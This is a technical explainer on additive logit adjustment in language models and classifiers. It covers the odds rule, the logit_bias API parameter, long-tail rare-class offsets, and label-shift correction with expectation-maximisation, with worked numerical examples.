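# Additive logit adjustment for controlling language model behaviour

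## What adding a number to a logit does

Additive logit adjustment changes what a language model writes without retraining it. At each step, the model gives every possible next piece of text a score, called a logit, and the person running the model adds a number to some of those scores before the software picks the next piece. Adding a positive number makes a piece of text more likely, and adding a negative number makes it less likely. If a behaviour depends on particular pieces of text, such as the opening words of a refusal, the signal that ends an answer or the word "yes", the adjustment also makes that behaviour more or less likely. Statisticians have long used the same method on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, to keep rare categories from being overlooked and to correct for changes since training in how common each category is.

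### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. The sentence "ChatGPT is great!" has six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The space before "is" belongs to the token. A word with a leading space and the same word without one are different vocabulary entries, each with its own score.

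The model takes in a prefix, meaning the prompt together with the tokens generated so far, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit. Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: raise $e$ to the power of each logit, then divide by the total, so that token $i$ with logit $\ell_i$ gets

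$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer prefix. It repeats this until it draws an end-of-text token or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it. One early token can change the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that opens with "Sorry" tends to continue very differently from one that opens with "Sure".

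### The odds rule

An offset, written $\delta$, is a number that the software adds to a logit before applying the softmax. Its effect follows from the formula above. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $p_i/p_j = e^{\ell_i - \ell_j}$, because both have the same denominator and it cancels. Add $\delta$ to token $i$ alone and the ratio becomes $e^{\delta}\,p_i/p_j$. So the offset multiplies the token's odds against every other token by $e^{\delta}$, and its odds against all the others together by the same factor. A token that had probability $p$ now has

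$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}.$$

An offset of 1 multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72. Its effect on the probability depends on where the token started:

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 24.5 | 0.96 |

The token at 0.50 gains 23 percentage points, while the other two gain between 6 and 8. A near-certain token has little room to rise, and a rare one stays fairly rare even after its odds nearly triple. Predicting how much more often a model will refuse under an offset of 1 therefore requires knowing how likely a refusal already was on each prompt.

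Adding $\delta$ to one token's logit multiplies the probability of every other token by the same factor, $1/(1 - p + p\,e^{\delta})$, where $p$ is the adjusted token's original probability. The other tokens' odds relative to one another therefore don't change. For example, if raising the logit of "yes" halves the probability of "no", it also halves the probability of "perhaps".

Adding the same number $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{c}$, which cancels. Only differences between offsets matter, so the baseline can be chosen freely. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) fitted one offset for every token in a model's vocabulary and fixed the baseline by subtracting the average offset from each.

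Two offsets can change the odds between two tokens equally but affect the rest of the vocabulary differently. Raising the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowering the logit of "no" by 1 both multiply the odds of "yes" against "no" by 2.72. If "yes" and "no" each start with a probability of 0.40 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.20, raising "yes" increases its probability to 0.64 and reduces the others' share to 0.12. Lowering "no" increases the probability of "yes" only to 0.54 and the others' share to 0.27. Raising "yes" is therefore better for getting a clean yes-or-no answer, but it leaves less room for answers like "it depends".

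### Temperature, masks and changes further back

Temperature rescales logits instead of shifting them. Dividing every logit by a number $T$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. At $T = 0.5$, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, while even odds stay even. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution but never changes which token is most likely, whereas adding an offset to a token's logit can.

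The effect of an offset depends on the temperature. If the software adds $\delta$ to a token's logit and then divides all the logits by $T$, it multiplies the token's odds by $e^{\delta/T}$, so an offset of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at $T = 1$ and by 7.4 at $T = 0.5$. At a temperature of zero, the software by convention always takes the top token, so an offset affects a given step only if it changes which token is on top.

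Masking a token means adding minus infinity to its logit. The token's probability falls to exactly zero, and the remaining probabilities scale up so that they sum to one. Software that forces output into a fixed format masks every token that would break it.

Prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering also change the logits, but indirectly. A prompt changes the model's input. It can include a conditional instruction ("decline if the question is about medication, otherwise answer"), but it uses up some of the limited length of text that the model can process. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and so can change the logits on every prefix. It requires access to the weights or to a provider's training service. Activation steering changes the intermediate values from which the model computes the logits, which also requires access to the model's internals.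 An offset changes only the last step before the softmax. Cohen and colleagues call their version, one list of offsets applied everywhere, "deliberately weak" because it cannot express an arbitrary dependence on the prompt, but it takes up no room in the prompt and requires no gradients.

### Fixed and context-dependent offsets

A fixed offset is the same for every prompt and every position in the text, while the software recomputes a context-dependent offset from each prefix.

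OpenAI's frequency and presence penalties, both meant to curb repetition, are context-dependent logit offsets. If the model has generated token $j$ $c_j$ times so far, the frequency penalty subtracts $c_j$ times its coefficient from the token's logit, and the presence penalty subtracts its own coefficient once $c_j$ is at least 1. With both coefficients at 0.5, a token that has appeared once loses 1 from its logit, and one that has appeared three times loses 2, which divides its odds by 7.4.

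How much an offset can do depends almost entirely on whether it may vary with the prefix. For any prefix, and any target distribution that gives every token some probability, the softmax returns the target exactly if each token's offset is the logarithm of its target probability minus the logarithm of its current probability. Offsets that vary with the prefix can therefore reproduce the next-token probabilities of practically any other model, including a fine-tuned one, provided someone can compute them. Requiring the adjustment to be additive thus rules out very little, and the main restriction comes from using the same offsets for every prefix. Cohen and colleagues frame their problem similarly. They derive the best possible correction for each prefix, then ask how much of it a single fixed list of offsets can recover.

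### The logit_bias control

Developers usually apply fixed offsets through a request parameter called `logit_bias`. In OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, this parameter assigns token IDs values from −100 to 100, and the service adds each value to the token's logit before sampling. OpenAI says that values between −1 and 1 make a token somewhat less or more likely, while values like −100 or 100 should ban it or force it. Under the odds rule, an offset of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about $10^{43}$, enough to overcome any gap between logits likely to occur in practice.

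A logit bias acts on tokens, and a word is not always one token. In an example on an OpenAI help page, discouraging "time" after "Once upon a" takes a bias of −100 on two tokens, one with the leading space and one without. Even then, the word can appear with a capital letter or in smaller pieces. A bias on a fragment of one word also affects every other word that contains the fragment. Another example puts a bias of +5 on " microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup. That multiplies the token's odds by 148, so a probability of one in a thousand would rise to about 13%. OpenAI suggests a smaller value if the model then repeats the word too often, which can happen because the bias applies at every later position.

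Stopping is easier to control with a logit adjustment because it depends on a single token. *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a documentation page for a Java library that calls OpenAI's API, gives an example that adds −100 to the logit of the end-of-text token to prevent the model from generating it.

It is harder to tell which current models accept the parameter. OpenAI's help page limits `logit_bias` to "supported Chat Completions models" without naming them. OpenAI also warns that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and the settings that return token probabilities unless they have switched reasoning off. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide does not mention `logit_bias`.

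Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, and its spring 2026 documentation, which covers models up to GPT-5.5, lists `logit_bias` among the parameters that reasoning models do not support. Its mid-2025 documentation did too. Microsoft's general Azure reference still includes the parameter, so its presence in a reference page is poor evidence that any given model will act on it. The hosted OpenAI models most likely to accept it are older ones that answer without a reasoning stage, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI still listed in summer 2026.

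Anthropic's Claude models accept requests written for OpenAI's interface, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists `logit_bias` as ignored. A developer who sends an offset gets an ordinary answer with no error, and could easily conclude that the offset was too small. Newer Claude models also restrict temperature, rejecting any value below 1.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, don't have this problem, because whoever runs the model can add anything to its logits. Cohen and colleagues note that the major software packages for running models document a logit-bias control, and they ran their experiments on three fairly small open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. To fit the offsets, their method also needs the probability that the model gave to each token it sampled, which OpenAI's newest reasoning models no longer return.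 Customers of a hosted model could therefore have no good way to choose offsets even if the provider accepted them.

### Judging an offset over many prompts

The odds rule describes what an offset does at one step on one prefix. Anyone who deploys an offset wants to know its effect over thousands of prompts, which takes some statistical terms to describe.

The prompt distribution is the mix of prompts a model receives in a given use. A bank's help desk gets mostly questions about cards and transfers, while a coding assistant gets mostly broken programs. Cohen and colleagues define an offset's quality as an average over such a mix, so whether an offset is good by their definition depends on the mix.

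The prior, or base rate, of a behaviour is how often it occurs across a whole set of inputs. If the bank's assistant refuses 30 of every 1,000 requests, its prior of refusal is 3%. The same model could have a quite different prior on the coding assistant's prompts.

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, of the messages that a well-calibrated spam filter rates at 70%, 70% are spam. Adding an offset to a logit can make a model less well calibrated. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 on each of a set of questions, and "yes" is correct for half of them. An offset of 1 raises that probability to 0.73, but "yes" is still correct for only half of the questions.

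Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. If a model makes half its predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes the other half at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.05.

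KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $q$ and $p$ is zero when they are identical, and swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value. With just two possible tokens and natural logarithms, an offset that moves one token from 0.50 to 0.73 gives a divergence of 0.11 for the new distribution from the old one. The same offset moving a token from 0.90 to 0.96 gives 0.03. Cohen and colleagues use KL divergence as a penalty. Their objective is the reward for the answers minus a multiple of the divergence from the original model, so a change that increases the divergence improves the objective only if the reward rises by more than the penalty.

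An offset has an exact effect on a token's odds at a single step. This does not guarantee an equally exact effect on refusals, which can be worded in many ways and span many tokens. There is also the question of calibration, or whether the adjusted probabilities still match how often things happen. Another question is whether an offset transfers between uses. If the bank tunes an offset on its own customers' questions until the refusal rate is right, the same number may or may not be right for the coding assistant.

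## Offsets that protect rare classes

Choosing the size of an offset requires deciding what counts as a good result. Researchers in image classification have worked out in detail how to set offsets for one goal, stopping a classifier from neglecting its rare classes. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) derived the offset for each class using only its frequency in the training data. Their classes are kinds of object in a photograph and the output is one label, so the problem is much simpler than controlling a long text.

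Data are long-tailed when a few classes supply most of the examples and many rare classes share the rest. Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, add that the rare classes together matter a great deal, even though each has few examples, and mention rare species and defective industrial products. In iNaturalist 2018, a standard benchmark of wildlife photographs, the 8,142 species have between 2 and 1,000 training images each.

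### Balanced error

Suppose 5% of the parts leaving a factory are defective, and a classifier has to find them from photographs. A classifier that passes every part is right 95% of the time but useless, because it catches no defects. Another classifier catches 80% of the defective parts but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Its overall error rate is 10.5%, about twice that of the first classifier. Training for plain accuracy therefore pushes a model towards ignoring the rare class unless the evidence is clear.

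Balanced error is the average of the error rates of the separate classes, with each class counting equally. For $L$ classes,

$$\mathrm{BER} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{y=1}^{L} P(\text{prediction} \neq y \mid \text{true class is } y).$$

The classifier that passes everything makes no errors on sound parts and is wrong on every defective one, so its balanced error is 50%. The other classifier's error rates are 10% and 20%, for a balanced error of 15%.

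Using balanced error implies a judgement about how serious each kind of mistake is. With 19 sound parts for every defective one, a missed defect adds as much to the balanced error as 19 false alarms. A factory might reasonably prefer a different ratio. Menon and colleagues note that the method extends to other weightings of the errors, but they study the balanced case.

### Deriving the offset

The best classifier for balanced error follows from the definition in three steps.

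1. One minus the balanced error is the average, over classes, of the probability of a correct prediction. Write $h(x)$ for the class that the classifier picks for input $x$. Then this average equals $\frac{1}{L}\sum_x P(x \mid h(x))$, because each input adds to the total only through the class picked for it. To make the sum as large as possible, pick for each input the class $y$ with the largest $P(x \mid y)$, which is the class under which that input is most likely.

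2. A classifier estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the class given the input, and not $P(x \mid y)$. Bayes' rule connects them: $P(x \mid y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)/P(y)$. The factor $P(x)$ is the same for every class and doesn't affect which class wins. The best choice is therefore the class with the largest $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$.

3. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If the softmax returns the true probabilities, the logit $\ell_y$ equals $\log P(y \mid x)$ plus a number common to all classes, which again makes no difference. Writing $\pi_y$ for the frequency of class $y$, the rule is to pick the class with the largest

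$$\ell_y - \log \pi_y.$$

Each class therefore gets a fixed offset, $\delta_y = -\log \pi_y$.

In the factory, the defective class gets an offset of 3.00 and the sound class gets 0.05. The difference of 2.94 multiplies the odds of "defective" by 19. For a part with a 10% chance of being defective, the odds rise from 1 to 9 up to 19 to 9, so the classifier flags it. The classifier flags every part whose chance of being defective exceeds the base rate of 5%.

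If 100 parts each have a 10% chance of being defective, flagging them all catches about 10 defects and raises about 90 false alarms. Flagging them all is still the best decision for balanced error, which counts missing 10 defects as worse than raising 90 false alarms.

The idea is older than neural image classifiers. Menon and colleagues trace it to work on two-class problems from around 2000 and to the correction statisticians apply when they oversample a rare outcome.

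### Fisher consistency and its premises

A method is Fisher consistent for balanced error if it reaches the best possible decision rule given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Subtracting $\log \pi_y$ has this property, as the derivation shows. Several competing methods would settle on the wrong boundary between classes even under those conditions.

The guarantee depends on the logits being true log-probabilities, up to a shared constant, which no real network achieves. Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, point out that the argument still requires good calibration, a weaker condition, and found that networks trained with a logit adjustment were poorly calibrated by default.

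The person setting the offsets also needs to know the class frequencies. They can count the training labels if labels exist, or estimate the frequencies if they don't.

Unlimited data is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because rare classes have few examples by definition. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, studied the version of the method that applies the offset during training. They bounded how far a model's balanced error can be from the best achievable when its training loss is slightly above the minimum. For this method, the bound loosens at least in proportion to one over the frequency of the rarest class, so it is at least 100 times looser when that class makes up one example in 10,000 than when it makes up one in 100. They also propose a different family of losses for which the factor would be only 10.

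### The strength parameter

In practice, Menon and colleagues multiply the offset by a strength parameter $\tau$ and pick the class with the largest $\ell_y - \tau\log\pi_y$. Setting $\tau = 0$ leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and $\tau = 1$ gives the rule derived above.

They justify other values of $\tau$ by miscalibration. Neural networks are often overconfident, meaning their logits are too far apart. Suppose a network's logits are exactly twice the true log-probabilities. If a part has a 10% chance of being defective, the network puts that chance at only 1.2%, or log-odds of −4.39. Adding 2.94 brings the log-odds to −1.45, and the classifier still passes the part. With $\tau = 2$ the offset doubles to 5.89, the log-odds become 1.49, and the classifier correctly flags the part. Using $\tau = 2$ here gives the same decision as halving the logits to undo the overconfidence and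 then applying the ordinary offset.

Sanchez Aimar and colleagues instead interpret $\tau$ as a choice of which mix of classes to prepare for. If the model is well calibrated, an adjustment of strength $\tau$ is correct for data in which class $y$ has a frequency proportional to $\pi_y^{1-\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$, all classes are equally common. At $\tau = 2$, the rarest classes become the most common, and the factory's classifier behaves as though 95% of parts were defective.

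If $\tau = 2$ works best on some test, we therefore still don't know why. The network may be overconfident, or the test may reward favouring rare classes. Menon and colleagues suggest choosing $\tau$ by a measure of calibration on held-out data, or fixing $\tau = 1$ and training the network to be better calibrated.

### Building the offset into training

Instead of adjusting a finished model, its developers can put the adjustment into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For an example whose true class is $y$, the logit-adjusted loss is

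$$-\log \frac{e^{\ell_y + \tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{\ell_k + \tau\log\pi_k}}.$$

During training, the software adds $\log\pi_y$ to each logit instead of subtracting it. This lowers the scores of rare classes the most, so the network must learn larger logits for them to classify their training examples correctly. After training, the software drops the added term. With $\tau = 1$, training pushes the sum $\ell_y + \log\pi_y$ towards the ordinary log-probability, so the logit approaches the log-probability minus $\log\pi_y$, which matches the earlier rule.

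Menon and colleagues expect the two versions to agree for models simple enough to have a single best solution. A deep network can reach many solutions, and the added term may change which one it reaches. The added term also doesn't change the mix of training examples. *Balanced Softmax*, a widely used loss published in 2020, is the same as this loss at $\tau = 1$, and *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) notes that a network trained with it on naturally imbalanced batches still learns more from common classes than from rare ones.

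Applying both versions corrects for class frequency twice. The trained logits already have $\log\pi_y$ taken out, so subtracting it again is equivalent to setting $\tau = 2$. In the factory example, the classifier would flag every part with more than about a 0.3% chance of being defective. The same mistake can arise when the logit-adjusted loss is combined with loss weighting, an older remedy that multiplies the loss on each example by one over its class's frequency. Each method is Fisher consistent by itself, but using both at full strength is not.

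### Why rescaling the logits is not equivalent

A popular alternative, weight normalisation, shrinks the final-layer weights of the common classes. In effect, it divides each class's logit by a measure of how common the class is, whereas the offset method subtracts such a measure from the logit.

Dividing logits by class frequencies can lower a rare class's score instead of raising it. If the factory's classifier gives a part a logit of −1 for "defective" and 1 for "sound", the offsets change these to 2.00 and 1.05, and "defective" wins. Dividing the original logits by the frequencies gives −20 and 1.05, which puts "defective" further behind. Menon and colleagues observe that when a rare class has a negative logit and any other class has a positive one, this rescaling can never give the rare class the highest score.

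The outcome also depends on the baseline of the logits, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to both original logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but dividing by the frequencies then gives 180 for "defective" and 11.6 for the other class, so "defective" wins.

The most common form of weight normalisation divides each class's weights by their size, on the assumption that common classes end up with larger weights. Menon and colleagues found that whether they do depends on the training algorithm. Common classes had larger weights after training with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but with Adam, another standard algorithm, weight size was either unrelated to class frequency or smaller for common classes.

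Multiplicative adjustments may still be useful in the training loss. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) argues that additive adjustments mainly help early in training, while multiplicative ones matter most when training continues after a large network already classifies all its training examples correctly. The paper proposes a loss that uses both.

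### Results on synthetic and real images

Menon and colleagues first tested the offset on a problem with a known solution. They drew points from two round Gaussians on a plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with only 5% of the points in the first class. The best boundary for balanced error is the line through the origin, midway between the two centres. A classifier trained for plain accuracy places the line closer to the rare class, because the imbalance subtracts $\log 19$ from that class's log-odds at every point. The offset corrects this by adding $\log 19$ back.

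They trained linear classifiers on 10,000 points, tested them on another 10,000 and repeated the experiment 100 times. The logit-adjusted loss came close to the best possible balanced error, as did the offset applied after training when its strength was suitable. Weight normalisation made the results worse at every strength they tried.

The tests on photographs used long-tailed versions of standard datasets. In CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, the commonest class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. This table gives the balanced error, in per cent, on test images:

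| Dataset | Classes | No adjustment | Offset, τ = 1 | Offset, best τ | Adjusted loss, τ = 1 | Weight normalisation, best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 27.16 | 22.60 | 19.08 | 22.33 | 21.50 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 61.64 | 58.24 | 57.90 | 56.11 | 58.76 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 53.11 | 49.66 | 49.56 | 48.89 | 49.37 |
| iNaturalist | 8,142 | 38.66 | 33.98 | 33.80 | 33.64 | 34.10 |

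An untuned offset cut the error by three to five points on every dataset. Tuning $\tau$ removed another 3.5 points on CIFAR-10-LT but made very little difference elsewhere. The columns for the best $\tau$ are somewhat optimistic, because a developer has to choose $\tau$ without knowing which value will do best on the test.

Weight normalisation failed on the synthetic data but did better on photographs. Once tuned, it slightly beat the tuned offset on ImageNet-LT and was close behind it on iNaturalist. Fisher consistency is evidently not the only factor that determines results on real data.

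The offset improves recognition of rare classes but somewhat worsens recognition of common ones. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) tested the post-training offset on ImageNet-LT and reported the share of each class's test images that the network recognised. The average share rose from 8.8% to 28.2% for classes with fewer than 20 training images, and fell from 66.0% to 61.4% for classes with more than 100.

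Zhu and colleagues also found that, when data are limited, $\tau = 1$ was not the best strength for the logit-adjusted loss on most of their datasets. On Places-LT, a set of scene photographs, the best value was 1.3, which raised average recognition from 29.4% to 30.1%. They chose that value using the test images, so the true gain may be a little smaller. Cortes and colleagues showed that the logit-adjusted loss is not consistent for balanced error when $\tau$ differs from 1, so a developer who tunes $\tau$ for a better measured result loses that guarantee.

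### When the network's own prior differs from the training frequencies

The rule subtracts the log of each class's frequency on the assumption that the network has absorbed exactly those frequencies. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, dispute this. They measure what they call the effective prior by running the trained network over its $N$ training inputs and averaging the probabilities that it gives to each class:

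$$\hat\pi_y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_n).$$

On a version of CIFAR-100-LT with a 200-to-1 imbalance, the network favoured the most common classes more than their frequencies would imply, and the remaining classes less. Zhu and colleagues later measured the same kind of gap on CIFAR-100-LT with a 100-to-1 imbalance, where the average probability given to rare classes was 72% below their frequencies, and on ImageNet-LT, where it was 13% below. Correcting a 72% shortfall requires increasing the offset by about 1.3.

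Bhat and colleagues replaced $\pi_y$ with $\hat\pi_y$ in the offset and changed nothing else. They repeated the two-cloud experiment with an imbalance of 100 to 1, which leaves only about 100 rare points to learn from. Offsets based on frequencies partly corrected the boundary, and offsets based on the effective prior moved it very close to the best one.

The improvement on photographs was smaller. On CIFAR-100-LT at 100 to 1, accuracy on a balanced test set was 47.6% with no adjustment, 52.9% with label frequencies and 53.4% with the effective prior, so label frequencies alone gave most of the gain. On CIFAR-10-LT at 200 to 1, the figures were 77.0%, 78.3% and 79.4%, so the effective prior gave nearly double the gain from label frequencies.

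The same experiments confirm that correcting for class frequency twice does harm. Accuracy fell when Bhat and colleagues subtracted the log class frequencies from the logits of networks already retrained with the logit-adjusted loss on ImageNet-LT. Subtracting the log of the effective prior instead raised accuracy, because that prior is measured on the retrained network and contains only the bias that remains after training. On CIFAR-10-LT with a class imbalance of 200 to 1, subtracting it raised one retrained network's accuracy from 80.8% to 85.8%.

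A result in *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may have a similar explanation. They applied a frequency-based offset to a Places-LT classifier whose last layer had already had class-balanced retraining, and which did better on rare classes than on common ones. The offset lowered overall accuracy from 44.7% to 44.5%, and accuracy on common classes from 37.9% to 30.4%.

*Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) describes a component that learns a substitute for class counts from the network's intermediate features during training.

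### When rare classes look different in use

The derivation also assumes that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in training as in use, and that only the class frequencies may change. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that training itself can break this assumption. They used the logit-adjusted loss to adapt CLIP, a large model already trained on images and their captions, to long-tailed datasets.

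Even with the logit adjustment, retraining all of CLIP's weights raised accuracy on common classes and lowered it on rare ones. Its overall accuracy was lower than that from training only a new final layer, at 72.9% versus 73.5% on ImageNet-LT and 46.4% versus 48.5% on Places-LT. Shi and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of training and test images. For rare classes, full retraining had changed how the representations of training images were distributed, and test images from the same class no longer followed that distribution.

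This distortion adds a term to the correction, the logarithm of $P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y)/P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y)$. The term varies with the input, so a fixed offset for each class cannot correct for it, and estimating it would take many more examples of the rare classes than anyone has. Shi and colleagues avoid the distortion by retraining only a small part of the model. Retraining even an arbitrary 0.1% to 2% of the weights worked better than retraining all of them, and it kept the training and test images of rare classes consistent with each other.

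### Best on average, not on every input

Even when every premise holds, the guarantee covers only the average over whole classes. The offset gives the decision rule with the lowest balanced error, but that rule can be wrong most of the time on a particular kind of input, such as the parts with a 10% chance of being defective. The guarantee also covers only which class scores highest, and the adjusted probabilities are generally not calibrated for the original data.

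When the logits are not true log-probabilities, different inputs can require different corrections. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on far more cats than leopards. It gives a clear photograph of a leopard 56% for "cat" and 44% for "leopard". A distant, partly hidden leopard gets 70% and 30%, and a real cat gets 67% and 33%. Raising the logit of "leopard" by 0.3 corrects the clear photograph and keeps the cat correctly classified, but the hidden leopard is still classified as a cat. Correcting it takes an offset of more than 0.85, and any offset above 0.71 misclassifies the real cat as a leopard.

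## Offsets that correct for changed base rates

When some classes have become more or less common since training, the person running a classifier often wants probabilities that fit current inputs rather than the lowest balanced error. A fixed offset can also correct the probabilities for this change, and its size again depends only on class frequencies.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that uses a classifier to sort customer messages and sends a message to a human whenever the classifier is less than 90% confident. One message in ten was a complaint when the bank chose that threshold, but after a service outage the share rises to four in ten. The classifier's probabilities still reflect the old rate, so they are now too low for complaints.

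### Label shift and the prior ratio

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. At the bank, complaints are more common than before, but complaints and other messages each read the same as they always did.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, contrast label shift with covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the input, does not. A classifier with correct probabilities needs no correction under covariate shift. Label shift is the more natural assumption when the class causes the input. Pneumonia causes the signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, so an epidemic produces more such X-rays without changing what they look like. The same cough is then more likely to be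 due to pneumonia than it was a month earlier.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Write $\pi_y$ for the old frequency of class $y$ and $\pi'_y$ for the new one. Then

$$P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}, \qquad P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,\pi'_y}{P_{\text{new}}(x)}.$$

Under label shift, $P(x \mid y)$ is the same in both equations. Dividing the second by the first removes it:

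$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi'_y}{\pi_y}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{new}}(x)}.$$

The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. In terms of logits, each class gets the offset

$$\delta_y = \log\frac{\pi'_y}{\pi_y}.$$

If the new frequencies are all equal, this becomes $-\log\pi_y$ plus a constant, which is the rule for balanced error.

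At the bank, the offset is $\ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39$ for complaints and $\ln(0.6/0.9) = -0.41$ for everything else. Only the difference between the offsets, $\ln 6 = 1.79$, affects the probabilities, so the correction multiplies the odds of "complaint" by 6. A message with a complaint probability of 0.20 has odds of 1 to 4, which become 6 to 4, or a probability of 0.60.

Counting messages gives the same answer. Before the outage, a group of 50 messages with a score of 0.20 would have contained 10 complaints and 40 other messages. The outage multiplies the share of complaints by four and cuts the share of other messages by a third, so the 10 complaints become 40 and the 40 other messages become about 27. Complaints are then 60% of the group.

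The correction also changes which messages go to a human. A message that scored 0.60 for "complaint" now scores 0.90, just enough for automatic handling. A message that scored 0.05 was 95% likely to be something else, but it now scores 0.24 and needs human review.

### Estimating the new base rate by expectation-maximisation

The formula requires the new base rate, but the new messages have no labels from which to calculate it. Averaging the classifier's predictions over these messages gives too low an estimate, because the predictions still reflect the old rate. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. They point out that if it later predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, the true rate is probably above 5%.

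*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, a 2023 paper on the assumptions behind such estimates, traces work on the problem back to at least 1966. Two methods still lead the field, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). One of them is expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the class of each new message. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, applied it to this problem in 2002:

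1. Start with the old class frequencies as the estimate of the new ones.
2. Correct the classifier's probabilities for every new input, using the prior-ratio formula with the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new inputs. The averages are the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose that the bank's classifier gives only two scores. It flags 80% of complaints and 10% of other messages. With complaints at 10%, a flagged message has a 0.47 chance of being a complaint and an unflagged one a 0.02 chance. After the outage it flags 38% of all messages, and EM proceeds like this:

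| Pass | Estimated share of complaints | Probability for a flagged message | Probability for an unflagged message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 40% | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Each pass raises the estimated base rate, which raises the corrected probabilities, which raises the estimate again. The estimate settles at 40%, where the average of the corrected probabilities equals the base rate used to correct them. This is also the base rate that makes the new scores most likely.

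Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested them on sets where one class made up between 10% and 90% of the cases. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7%. Correcting with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% from using the true share. They also trained on three medical datasets with equal classes and tested on sets where one class made up 20% of the cases. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer, where the classifier was already good.

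When the class frequencies had not changed, the adjustment lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the new frequencies fit the data significantly better than the old ones, and adjusting only if they do.

EM requires reasonably accurate probabilities, the old class frequencies and a batch of new inputs. It estimates the new class frequencies from the whole batch, so it cannot correct a single message on its own. On the artificial data, a batch of 100 new cases gave estimates about as good as a batch of 1,000.

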